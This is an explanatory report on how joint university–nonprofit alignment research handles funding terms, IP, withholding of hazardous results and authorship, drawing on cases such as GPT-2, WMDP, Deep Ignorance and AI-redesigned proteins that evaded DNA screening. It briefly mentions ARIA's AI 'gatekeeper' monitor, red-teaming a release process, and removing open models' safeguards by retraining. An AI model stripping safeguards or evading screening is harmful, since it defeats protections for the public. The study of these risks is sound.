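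If a report describes the method, the team can no longer control who sees it. Anyone can use the Freedom of Information Act to ask DSIT for information it holds. Clause 13.5 gives the department "absolute discretion" to determine whether the information is exempt. The department promises to take reasonable steps, where it can, to tell the recipient about a request, but it need not consult the recipient before disclosing information about the recipient or the grant.

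The method might well qualify for the exemptions that protect national security or public safety. But the clause lets the department decide that rather than the recipient, so a team that thinks the method is exempt cannot block disclosure if the department disagrees. A requester who is refused can still complain to the Information Commissioner, who enforces the act.

The confidentiality clause gives the recipient limited protection. It forbids the recipient to disclose the government's confidential information without consent, but the government makes no equally explicit promise to protect the recipient's. English law may still protect information that a team shares in confidence, but DSIT may pass the recipient's confidential information to other departments and contractors, provided it discloses only what is necessary and obtains promises of confidentiality.

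The team could instead report that it has found a serious weakness and leave out the details. The government can't disclose a method it does not hold, although it would still have a licence to use the method. This approach is riskier if the team promised a paper or a dataset as a deliverable. The department could then conclude that the project was not making satisfactory progress, suspend payments and demand its money back, though it must first give the team a chance to fix any problem the department considers fixable.

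A team that expects to find hazards should therefore agree on flexible deliverables at the start, such as "a paper or a confidential briefing". Where the team records its plans for withholding results also matters, because if the documents in the agreement conflict, the funding letter takes priority over the standard terms, and the grant application comes last. A promise in the application to screen results for danger would not override the government's licence, but a sentence in the funding letter could. AISI warns applicants that the terms are "typically not negotiable".

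The government may be sympathetic to a recipient that wants to keep a dangerous method private. AISI exists to reduce risks from AI, so it has good reasons to agree, and it has contacts who could help fix the weakness the method exploits. But the first grants are too recent to show how AISI will use its powers, and because the licence is irrevocable, a recipient is also relying on the judgement of future officials.

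### Publication limits that depend on the funder

When applicants asked whether they would need approval to publish, AISI replied that any restrictions would vary case by case with the source of the money and the type of project. It expected ordinary grant reporting rules to apply in general, but said that projects backed by venture capital might face further limits on commercial or sensitive information. It told applicants to check with the funder before releasing results.

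This flexibility could help a nonprofit that wants some results withheld. It is awkward for a university, which needs to know about any publication restriction before it accepts the money. If the funder promises only to discuss the matter later, the university cannot know whether a doctoral student can publish a thesis. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also asks applicants to describe how they will share or apply their findings, so they have to plan for publication before they know what limits they will face.

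The sample agreement could restrict publication because it defines confidential information to include anything the parties develop "in the course of delivering the Funded Activities". The recipient needs written consent to disclose confidential information that belongs to the government. Each project has a research sponsor, an AISI expert who may discuss the work with the team every month. If the sponsor contributes an important idea, the government could argue that it owns the idea and that the team needs permission to publish it.

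This reading is in tension with the agreement's terms that give recipients ownership of their results and provide funding to publish them. A university could remove the doubt by asking for a sentence confirming that it may publish ideas from these discussions.

Other public funding has fewer conditions. EPSRC's *Protecting your intellectual property* states that the council, which funds engineering and physical sciences, does not claim the intellectual assets from research it supports. EPSRC is part of UK Research and Innovation, another member of the coalition. Two teams in the same programme might therefore give the government different rights, though UK Research and Innovation could have set special terms for its Alignment Project grants.

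### ARIA's open terms for theory and software

ARIA is a public agency that funds ambitious research. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would use mathematical models and proofs to check whether another AI system's actions were safe. ARIA divided the work into technical areas and set very different rules for them.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024) sought researchers to develop the mathematics, and universities and charities could apply. Successful teams had to release software under both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so that users could choose either. Both licences are permissive, but Apache 2 also grants patent rights. Teams had to release papers and other material under a Creative Commons Attribution licence, which lets anyone reuse a work if they credit its author. A team that patented an invention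 had to accept a patent non-aggression pledge, which is broadly a promise not to use the patent to attack others.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for software teams, which offered £14.2 million in total, repeated these terms and gave reasons for them. ARIA wanted ideas to flow freely between teams. It also hoped the software would become a platform on which companies, governments and others could check claims about AI systems. People who distrust one another are more likely to accept such a check if all of them can inspect the tool.

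Neither call's intellectual-property terms include an exception for dangerous results. A nonprofit that keeps its results private by default could hardly accept these terms. An unpublished theorem might escape the requirement, since it covers only "intellectual property" and nobody can own a theorem. But a theory team that relied on this loophole would probably do badly in ARIA's reviews. ARIA planned to survey the programme's researchers confidentially twice a year about one another's work, and one criterion was whether other teams were using a team's outputs.

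In its theory call, ARIA also did not encourage proposals that involved more than one recipient institution, or groups unlikely to work together about once a week. A professor and a nonprofit who collaborated loosely might have done better to apply separately, since both would have had to publish their results under the same licences anyway.

### Why ARIA would not let a university host its machine-learning work

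ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single organisation that would adapt the most advanced AI models for use in the gatekeeper. In its *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024), ARIA said it wanted this work done in a secure environment, with measures to prevent leaks of model weights and even "most concrete algorithmic ideas". It thought most patentable inventions would be better kept as trade secrets, and expected much of the research to "not be public by default".

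ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for planning teams, which offered up to five teams a share of £1 million, warned that the new capabilities could be dangerous if misused. The organisation would therefore need a reliable process for deciding whether to release papers, weights or access to its models. ARIA also intended to have researchers from another part of the programme test this process for weaknesses.

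By June 2025 ARIA had dropped its stated preference for trade secrets. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) call for the £18 million award set no intellectual property requirements and asked applicants to propose their own. Applicants had to explain when they would patent an invention, keep it secret or release it openly, and how they would prevent the results from passing to a successor or an exclusive licensee that did not share the organisation's mission. They could treat ARIA's standard terms as the default and argue for changes.

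| | Theory and software teams | Machine-learning organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Can a university host the work? | Yes | No, but it can create a separate nonprofit |
| Papers | Creative Commons Attribution licence | Applicant proposes the terms |
| Software | MIT and Apache 2 licences | Applicant proposes the terms |
| Inventions | Non-aggression pledge for any patents | Applicant decides between patents, secrecy and open release |
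| Security | Open release of results | Secure environment to prevent leaks of weights and algorithmic ideas |

Companies and universities could not host the machine-learning work directly. ARIA explained in a footnote that it did not expect them to meet its standards for "robust organisational governance and security". It wanted a board whose sole mission was to ensure that decisions about developing and releasing the technology served humanity. A university's governing body could not easily commit to that sole mission because it is also responsible for teaching, finances and many unrelated fields of research.

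The footnote does not mention openness, but university rules against secret research would probably have caused trouble too. A project that hid its algorithmic ideas from most of the campus would break a policy like Stanford's. Security alone did not require so broad an exclusion, since some universities already run secure facilities for medical records. ARIA's demands on governance explain the exclusion better.

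A university could still create a nonprofit, alone or with partners, to do the work. ARIA allowed the two bodies to share staff, money and branding, but required separate boards and legal structures. Its examples were the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and the Alan Turing Institute, which works on data science and AI. The new organisation also needed at least £3.6 million from other funders, equal to 20% of ARIA's award.

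Such an arrangement would let a professor do confidential work without asking the university to host a secret project. But a professor who kept a university post might still have to report inventions to the university, and a student could not easily turn confidential work into a thesis. The university and the nonprofit would need to agree on these points before sharing staff.

### Why ARIA cancelled the award

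No organisation tested this model, because ARIA abandoned the selection in autumn 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that the most advanced AI models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the capabilities the new organisation was meant to develop would probably soon be available anyway. He had also thought ARIA would more likely than not choose none of the applicants.

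Dalrymple linked the low expected chance of choosing anyone to the falling value of the work. ARIA did not blame the secrecy, the governance requirements or the exclusion of universities. The cancellation is therefore little evidence of whether a university-affiliated nonprofit could have done the research securely.

Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, an updated plan from May 2026, that ARIA moved the £18 million to the programme's tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which will be open source. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now invites teams from universities, companies and nonprofits to build security software with machine-checked proofs.

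This change reduces the conflict with university rules but may increase the risk of speeding up AI progress. Dalrymple says ARIA hopes that leading AI companies will use the toolkit to improve their models' formal reasoning. He considers this a benefit for everyone, because better models would make the tools more useful and a proof checker is hard to fool. A nonprofit that fears faster AI progress could see the same outcome as a reason not to contribute, and it could not stop companies from using its code under the open terms.

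### What do philanthropic funders require?

Four private funders of alignment research do not seem to have published a standard grant agreement as detailed as DSIT's. They are Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Applicants may have to ask them for their terms.

Open Philanthropy funded MIRI after MIRI had made most of its research private, so it evidently did not require every grantee to publish. Coefficient Giving's current terms may be different, and they might not be the same for a university laboratory as for a nonprofit.

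The MacArthur Foundation, a large American charity, has a published intellectual property policy. It calls on grantees to share their work promptly and widely, and encourages open licences. Grantees ordinarily keep the copyright and the foundation receives a free licence to use or publish the work, an arrangement similar to that in DSIT's agreement.

MacArthur also accepts that some work may need limited or delayed release, and considers requests for this case by case. The policy refers to the legitimate interests of grantees, other funders, investigators and research participants. It does not single out danger to the public, so an alignment nonprofit with a hazardous result would have to argue that its legitimate interests include preventing harm. An explicit exception for information hazards would be clearer.

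### When two funders pay for one project

A project with two funders has to satisfy both sets of terms. If ARIA requires a team to release its software openly and DSIT wants a licence to the same software, the team can do both, because neither funder demands exclusive rights. A later funder could not get exclusive rights to that software, because the licences the team had already granted would remain valid.

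Funders' terms conflict when one requires release and another requires secrecy. Suppose a university accepts money under ARIA's open terms to write a tool for checking proofs, and a nonprofit then offers to pay for improvements on the condition that it can withhold any that make AI models more capable. The university can't accept this condition for code that ARIA has also paid for, because it would have to break one of the agreements as soon as the nonprofit wanted to withhold an improvement.

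A less obvious conflict arises if a team working under DSIT's sample agreement has promised a nonprofit that nobody will publish a result. The government doesn't have to publish anything, so the team could keep the result private for years without breaking the agreement. But it can't guarantee that nobody else will publish it. The team could only promise that it won't publish the result and that it will warn the nonprofit about any disclosure it learns of.

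AISI told applicants that they could accept co-funding if they declared it, but clauses 3.4 to 3.7 of the sample agreement are stricter. The recipient must tell DSIT about matching funding before receiving or using it, and DSIT can refuse permission at its sole discretion. The definition of matching funding covers "any contribution" towards the project's remaining eligible costs, which might include an engineer lent by a nonprofit as well as cash.

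ARIA is less strict about other funding. It prefers a project to have a defined scope under ARIA's terms, but lets other funders support related work. In a joint application, one organisation leads and ARIA treats the others as subcontractors. The lead organisation chooses the form of its agreement with them. A nonprofit subcontractor would depend on its contract with the lead university for any say over publication.

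Under ARIA's standard terms, recipients own their new intellectual property but must pay a small royalty if they assign or license it to an organisation outside the UK. A British university transferring its rights in code to an American nonprofit would therefore need to check whether the royalty applies. ARIA can change these terms for a particular programme, as it did for the open parts of Safeguarded AI.

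The simplest way to avoid a conflict is to divide the work. A university could use ARIA's money to build an open tool, while the nonprofit's staff used the nonprofit's machines to study how attackers might misuse the tool. The two sides would list in writing which results belonged to which project. This works less well if one university receives both grants and one is from DSIT, because the government's licence could be read to cover everything the university produces during the funding period.

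The division can also be unclear when a doctoral student is paid from both grants and writes one program for both projects, because each funder may then have a claim to it. The team should decide which grant will pay for a piece of work before anyone starts it, and get any change to a funder's terms in writing.

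## How have joint projects decided what to release, and when?

Joint projects that produced something hazardous have usually published the paper and withheld part of the material behind it, such as model weights, test questions or training data. In the best-documented AI cases, the researchers feared that someone would misuse this material, not that it would speed up AI development. Some projects used staged release, publishing a model or result in steps and watching for harm between them. Others shared the material only with vetted people or did not share it at all.

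### Releasing a model in steps

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, and released only the smallest of its four versions. The company feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over the next nine months.

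| Month in 2019 | Size of the model released | What OpenAI released with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper and a blog post |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four models, a simple detector and part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A report on the model's social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a better detector |

OpenAI was a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2 and decided to withhold the larger models. In March 2019, before releasing them, it announced a commercial arm, OpenAI LP. The nonprofit controlled the new company, which could take money from investors but capped their returns.

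OpenAI worked with four academic partners to study GPT-2. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use it. The University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting the model's output, and the University of Oregon worked on measuring its biases.

OpenAI's partners got the larger models under a non-commercial agreement, used them through a secure interface, or both. OpenAI published a summary of the agreement, which required a partner to report on its research every four weeks and send OpenAI each manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The partner also needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only "on safety grounds".

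Universities generally refuse terms like these, and the University of Oregon's policy allowed long delays only to secure intellectual property. But the partners may have signed something different. Solaiman and colleagues describe extensive negotiations and conclude that no standard agreement would suit everyone. A partner that used only the interface might not have signed the agreement. A university could also have argued that OpenAI was lending it software rather than sponsoring its research.

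The partners' findings helped OpenAI decide what to release. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of news stories generated by GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, compared with around 75% for the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions, which was close to the score for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the 774-million and 1.5-billion versions differed less than the 355-million and 774-million versions did. Releasing the largest model therefore seemed to add less risk than releasing the second largest had.

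OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse and found some people discussing it, but little evidence that they had the skills to attempt it. It attributed the discussion to media attention after the first release. If so, announcing that the larger models were too risky to release may have attracted some of the people OpenAI was worried about.

It is hard to tell whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI would have seen little misuse whether the delay gave people time to prepare or GPT-2 was never very dangerous. The forums also provided no evidence about governments and sophisticated criminals, who were the most capable of misusing the model.

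Students at two universities replicated GPT-2 during those nine months. Connor Leahy, then at the Technical University of Munich and later Conjecture's chief executive, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. His decision did not keep such a model private, because students at Brown University published a similar one in August 2019, partly to show that it was feasible, while OpenAI was still withholding its largest version.

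Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, built GROVER, a model that wrote fake news. They gave other researchers early access and released the model gradually. They argued that releasing large models helps defenders, because the largest GROVER model could detect text from GROVER models with 92% accuracy. OpenAI agreed that release had benefits, but replied that it also enables misuse and that detectors make mistakes.

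Staged release fails if material held back for a later stage leaks early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI first offered only through a hosted service in 2022. The model's weights leaked 12 days later.

OpenAI withheld GPT-2's larger versions for up to nine months, and during that time most outsiders could not repeat its tests on them. It also released only part of the training data, so even after the largest version came out in November, nobody outside OpenAI could retrain GPT-2 exactly.

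### Publishing a test without its most dangerous questions

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, tests AI models for knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, led the project. Its many co-authors came from the company Scale AI, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and universities including Berkeley, MIT and Stanford.

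The team wanted a public test because AI companies kept their own tests private, which made it hard for outsiders to study how to reduce the danger. But a public list of questions about weapons could itself help an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, describe their solution, which was to ask about knowledge that is close to the dangerous kind without being especially dangerous itself. They released 4,157 multiple-choice questions in March 2024, after three kinds of check:

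1. Experts flagged any question they considered sensitive, and the team immediately removed it.
2. Two more experts checked every biology and chemistry question, because most of the concerns were about those subjects.
3. Outside lawyers helped the team assess whether publication would comply with American export controls.

In the first check, a single expert could veto a question. A mistaken veto matters little in a benchmark with thousands of questions, because the rest are still usable, but it would remove the whole result from a paper about one theorem.

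Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions but used them to test their method of unlearning, which means training a model to forget something. On the public biology questions, the method cut one model's score from 65.5% to 29.3%, where random guessing would give 25%. Scores on the private questions were similar, both before and after unlearning. This suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute for more dangerous ones, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

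Publishing most of the questions let other researchers find a flaw in them. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions. They then compiled 868 questions that models could not easily answer from the answer choices alone. The 122 private questions might have the same flaw, which could partly explain why scores on the published and private questions were so similar, but outsiders cannot check this.

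WMDP also came with a collection of 24,453 biology papers for use in unlearning. SecureBio shares the collection through an online form, on which applicants list their affiliations and collaborators and agree not to pass it on without permission. The vetting is probably light, because the form includes an instruction to send an email if the collection has not arrived within 24 hours. The form restricts access only to the selection, since the papers themselves come from PubMed, a public database.

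Li and colleagues also did not share their keyword list or identify which paper each question came from. O'Brien and colleagues later needed a keyword list for their project, so they made their own by having a language model extract 6,178 terms from the papers.

Not every question missing from *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) was dangerous. The conference version has 3,668 questions, 489 fewer than the first version. According to the project's notes, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, some were removed because they were too long and others because they had too little potential for misuse.

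Questions that are safe to publish may be less informative. Epoch AI, a research group, thought WMDP's questions often resembled a science quiz more than real tasks. A model could do well on such a quiz without being much help in a laboratory.

### Keeping the questions for vetted researchers

In 2025 SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published results from a more realistic test, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to solve practical problems in laboratory work with viruses. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop its 322 questions, and several AI models did better than most human experts. The fear was that AI could give amateurs skills that had previously taken years of training.

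The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, but its developers did not make all the questions public. In *Latest from the FMF*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that supported the work, lists who can get them: safety teams, regulators and academics who study the safety of AI in biology. SecureBio publishes AI models' scores on a public dashboard, but few people can judge whether the questions were good.

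Keeping test questions private also makes the scores more trustworthy, even if the questions are harmless. AI companies train their models on text from the internet, so a model is more likely to have seen the answers to a public test.

But changes to a private test are hard for outsiders to follow. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, lists the full test at 279 questions instead of 322. The developer used only the 107 that do not require images, on which human experts scored 21.1%. Anyone comparing Beam with a model that took an earlier version needs to know which questions changed, and can't simply look them up.

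WMDP and the Virology Capabilities Test reflect different trade-offs between realism and openness. A test that closely resembles real laboratory work measures danger better, but people are more likely to learn something dangerous from its questions. A team that wants to publish everything may have to accept a less realistic test.

Researchers still split their benchmarks in this way. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) has 107 items, but the public can see only two paired examples. *BioDisclose* (2026) describes a more open plan that gives anyone access to the scoring rules, the analysis code, the overall results and edited descriptions of 24 scenarios, with placeholders for the dangerous details. Readers can use these to check how the researchers scored and analysed the answers, but can't run exactly the same test on a new model.

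### Releasing the models but not the data

EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and researchers at the University of Oxford published *Deep Ignorance* in August 2025. They wanted to protect models that anyone can download. Users can usually remove such a model's safeguards with a few hundred steps of retraining. The team tested whether a model would be harder to misuse if it had not been trained on hazardous text.

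The filter worked in two stages. A program looked for documents with at least two words from the keyword list, and a small AI model then identified which of those were about hazardous biology. In the strictest version, the team skipped the second stage and removed every document the keyword search flagged, about 8% of the total.

The filtered models scored much worse on hazardous biology and about as well as before on other subjects. These results held through 10,000 steps of retraining on related text, more than ten times as much retraining as earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use hazardous information if someone included it in a prompt.

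O'Brien and colleagues released 18 models and the filtering code but withheld their "dataset of filtered pretraining data", presumably the documents they had removed. They call this "an abundance of caution" and present it as a decision by all the authors, so readers can't tell whether the nonprofit, the university or the government institute asked for it.

A determined attacker with some money and skill could probably recover much of what the team withheld. The original text came from a public collection, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end AI chips.

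Other researchers cannot directly see what the filter got wrong. In one of the team's tests, the keyword search caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was irrelevant. The paper describes the kinds of text the filter tended to remove, but a biologist who suspects that it also removed useful medical knowledge would have to run the code to find out.

Each of the 18 models has 6.9 billion parameters, more than four times as many as the version of GPT-2 that OpenAI withheld in 2019. O'Brien and colleagues thought the models were safe to release partly because people could already download more capable ones. The danger of releasing a model depends on what else is available, so a team that withholds one should expect to reconsider before long.

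### Letting outsiders decide

In the AI projects so far, the people who made the hazardous material also decided who could see it. A biosecurity project gave part of that decision to a nonprofit. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft found that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software no longer detected them. DNA synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, use this software to try to block harmful orders.

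Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how the team treated the problem it had discovered like a software flaw and worked on it confidentially for ten months with outside partners. These included four DNA synthesis companies, according to *The Paraphrase Project*. The team published in *Science* on 2 October 2025, only after the companies had widely adopted improved software.

Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted more restraint. The team published the paper but gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit. Applicants for this material must explain who they are and how they plan to use it. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request,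 and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise of confidentiality.

The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material once the risk has fallen, and another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft has provided an endowment to pay for the service. An alignment project could easily overlook these points because grants usually end after a few years, but a dangerous dataset might need protection for much longer.

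The editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement, so the researchers could withhold dangerous details and still publish in a leading journal. But promising confidentiality could violate a policy like Stanford's, since the confidential material would be central to reproducing the study.

Outsiders can also decide whether to release a result. The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works to prevent pandemics, funded a study of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory biology. They planned to have an independent board of biosafety and national security experts review the results and decide whether and when to release them.

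*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial with the same design and is probably that study. Only 4 of the 77 participants with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 who had only the internet. Among those who stayed for the whole study, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of the internet-only group, but the overall result was fairly reassuring.

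If this was the same study, its release doesn't show what the board would have done with an alarming result. A board that blocked only alarming findings would make AI look safer than it is, which is selective reporting that universities want to prevent. A board could reduce the problem by promising to publish at least the main conclusion of every study it reviews.

An independent board could also protect the researchers who test a model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access during a staged release. Otherwise, testers might worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. GPT-2's academic partners could have had that worry, since OpenAI controlled both their access and their right to publish.

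Two proposals would give teams more general rules. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and Hanke, 2026) sorts pathogen data into five levels, according to how much the data could help an AI model learn dangerous skills. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) sets out risk levels for tools, criteria for deciding who has a legitimate need for them, and ways to verify users. Neither was written for alignment research, and a collection of prompts that make models misbehave would not fit neatly into levels meant for pathogen data.

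### Publishing a warning

Scientists sometimes decide that people need to know about a danger. In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that would be made of mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary life. Immune systems might be unable to fight them. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health that some members of the group had spent years working towards this technology. The group thought someone could build such bacteria within 10 to 30 years. The group published a 300-page technical report with the warning, according to JCVI, a genomics research institute.

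Secrecy would probably have done little good, because the people most likely to create mirror bacteria were well-meaning scientists who did not know how dangerous the bacteria might be. These scientists had to see the warning to act on it, and they had at least a decade to change course.

Of these cases, mirror bacteria most closely resemble acceleration risk, because the harm would come from legitimate researchers doing their normal work. The scientists responded by publishing more, and their warning gave people a reason to stop. An alignment team could follow their example if it discovered that a popular approach was dangerous. This would be much harder if the team discovered a way to make AI more capable, because publishing it would give companies a reason to go faster.

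### What did the projects have in common?

| Project | Feared harm | Who decided | What they released or withheld | What outsiders could not easily check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation and online abuse | OpenAI, with findings from its partners | Released four models over nine months, with part of the training data | The larger models, until their release |
| WMDP, March 2024 | Biological, chemical and cyber attacks | The project team, with experts and lawyers | Released 4,157 questions and withheld 122 | Whether the private questions resembled the public ones |
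| Mirror bacteria, December 2024 | Organisms that immune systems can't fight | The 38 authors | Published a warning and a long technical report | Little, since the report is public |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | Amateurs gaining expert laboratory skills | Probably SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety | Published scores and shared the questions with approved groups | The quality of the questions |
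| *Deep Ignorance*, August 2025 | Misuse of downloadable models | The authors jointly | Released 18 models and the code, and withheld the filtered data | Exactly which documents the filter had removed |
| Protein screening, October 2025 | Dangerous DNA orders that evade screening | Microsoft and its partners, then an IBBIS committee | Published the paper after a fix, with sensitive data available on request | The sensitive methods, without approval |

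In all five projects that withheld something, the researchers feared misuse. Four of the five were wholly or partly about biology, perhaps because biologists already had customs for restricting what they release. *BioSecBench-Refusal* describes restricting a full set of test items as "accepted biosecurity research practice".

The withheld material could also be separated from the main finding. The WMDP team could remove 122 questions and still have a benchmark, and the *Deep Ignorance* team could explain that filtering works without releasing the filtered text. Academics in these projects could still publish papers and get credit for them. A university can accept this kind of withholding fairly easily, as long as the researchers choose it themselves.

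Alignment theory is harder to separate into safe and dangerous parts. If a new explanation of how models learn would also help companies build more powerful ones, the team can't withhold the dangerous part and publish the rest, because the explanation itself is the danger. The team has to choose between publishing the idea, delaying it and keeping it private.

### Would anyone notice withheld alignment theory?

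None of these projects withheld alignment theory, and none withheld anything to avoid speeding up AI. MIRI, a nonprofit, did both, but its private programme was not a joint project with a university. These are only a handful of well-known cases, so a university and a nonprofit may have agreed to withhold a theory in some other project, and there are several reasons why outsiders might not have heard about it.

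Withheld theorems are harder for outsiders to notice than withheld datasets. A team that withholds a dataset has to explain why in the paper that used it, but a team usually withholds a theorem by publishing no paper, and it might not announce that decision in case a hint leads others to the idea.

University rules rarely let a nonprofit secure a veto over publication by contract, so a professor who agrees with its concerns would probably choose not to write the paper. This makes a written record of the decision less likely, and outsiders can't tell whether the professor withheld the work, lost interest in the topic or got stuck.

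Researchers also tend to keep unfinished work to themselves for ordinary reasons. Before OpenAI announced GPT-2, it did not know whether other laboratories would soon build something similar, and it was later "largely unable" to track attempts to replicate the model. An outsider is even less likely to learn about an unpublished theory than OpenAI was to learn about copies of its own widely discussed model. Leahy's decision not to release a copy of GPT-2 is known because he wrote about it publicly.

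Even a thorough search that found no cases would be weak evidence that none exist. If ten joint projects had each withheld a theory, and each decision had a 10% chance of becoming public, the probability that none became public would be 0.9^10, or about 35%.

It is also quite possible that few cases exist. A nonprofit that worries about acceleration risk may prefer to do its most sensitive work with its own staff, as MIRI did. Professors with doctoral students have a reason to avoid topics that might have to stay secret. Many theoretical results are too far from practical use for anyone to think them dangerous.

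Nonprofits and university departments could make these decisions easier to study by reporting how many results they withheld each year and roughly why, without describing the results. This would work best if several organisations combined their figures, because a count from a three-person team working on one problem could reveal that they had solved it.

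## How are authorship and credit divided?

Researchers who withhold a result usually give up public credit for it, at least for a while. Collaborators can argue about credit even when they publish everything, because the fields involved in alignment research have different customs for listing authors. AI systems now do part of the work, and researchers disagree about whether to list them as authors.

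### What the order of names means

Mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists usually list authors alphabetically. The American Mathematical Society explained in *The Culture of Research and Scholarship in Mathematics* (2004) that this is because joint work grows out of long discussions, and afterwards it often makes little sense to ask who contributed which idea. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it.

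Suppose a professor called Abbott and a nonprofit researcher called Young contribute equally to a theorem and list themselves alphabetically. A machine learning researcher may assume that Abbott did the work and Young supervised. Readers can't easily tell from the list that it is alphabetical, because two names in random order are alphabetical half the time. Five names in random order are alphabetical only once in 120 times, so short author lists most need a footnote explaining the order.

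Nonprofits also publish blog and forum posts, whose bylines can be less exact about who wrote what. MIRI's 2018 announcement of its nondisclosure policy appeared under the name "Nate". In a footnote, Nate Soares explained that he endorsed the post, had supplied many of its ideas and had written "a decent number of the words", and that other staff had contributed the rest. MIRI had used bylines in roughly this way for some time. Uncredited work on a blog post may not bother an employee, whose colleagues know who did what, but it is of little use to a student.

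*Logical Induction* (2016), MIRI's paper on assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, mixes the two academic customs for ordering authors. Scott Garrabrant comes first, followed by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor in alphabetical order. Four names would be in alphabetical order by chance one time in 24, so Garrabrant was probably the lead author and the order of the others probably doesn't reflect their contributions. All five gave MIRI addresses, although Benson-Tilsen came from a doctoral programme at Berkeley, so affiliations can understate a university's part in a paper.

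*The WMDP Benchmark* follows machine learning custom in how it lists authors. A footnote marks the first two, Nathaniel Li and Alexander Pan, as equal contributors, and the last is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit that led the project. *Deep Ignorance* lists Kyle O'Brien of EleutherAI first and Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's executive director, last, with authors from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford in between. Both papers list a nonprofit's leader last, where a university laboratory's paper would list the professor.

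*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), an early paper on inner alignment, is more explicit, with a note in its online version that four of the five authors contributed equally. Those four come first, in alphabetical order ignoring the "van" in Chris van Merwijk's name, and Garrabrant comes last.

### An engineer and a funder's adviser

The best-known written standard for authorship comes from medicine. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) expects every author to meet four conditions:

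1. Contribute substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. Draft the text or critically review its intellectual content.
3. Approve the final version.
4. Accept responsibility for the whole work, which includes helping to resolve questions about its accuracy or integrity.

The Contributor Roles Taxonomy, or CRediT, lists 14 roles, such as conceptualisation, methodology, software and writing the original draft. Authors use it to show who did what, but it doesn't set a threshold for authorship. Machine learning conferences generally don't require either standard, though a joint project can adopt both.

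A nonprofit's engineer who chooses how to measure the model's behaviour for a paper, writes the code and runs the tests meets the ICMJE's first condition for authorship. The professor can't then exclude the engineer by never sending a draft, because the ICMJE says anyone who meets the first condition should have the chance to meet the others. Under CRediT, the engineer's roles would be software, investigation and probably methodology. An engineer who only kept the computing cluster running would have a much weaker case for authorship. Legal ownership of the code doesn't affect either engineer's case.

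A funder's staff member who shaped the research question is harder to classify. Under the ICMJE's rules, providing money does not make someone an author, but contributing substantially to the conception of the work can count towards authorship. Suggesting a broad topic in a monthly meeting is probably not enough, though turning that topic into a testable hypothesis may be. The staff member would still need to work on the draft, approve it and take responsibility for it. Their CRediT role would be "conceptualisation" rather than "funding acquisition", which describes the people who obtained the money.

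Making the adviser an author would also let them, as the funder's employee, delay a paper that the funder had no contractual right to block. The team could thank the adviser in the acknowledgements instead, but if the adviser qualifies as an author, leaving them off the author list would hide the funder's influence from readers. It is easier to decide early whether the adviser will be closely involved in the research.

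### What unpublished work costs

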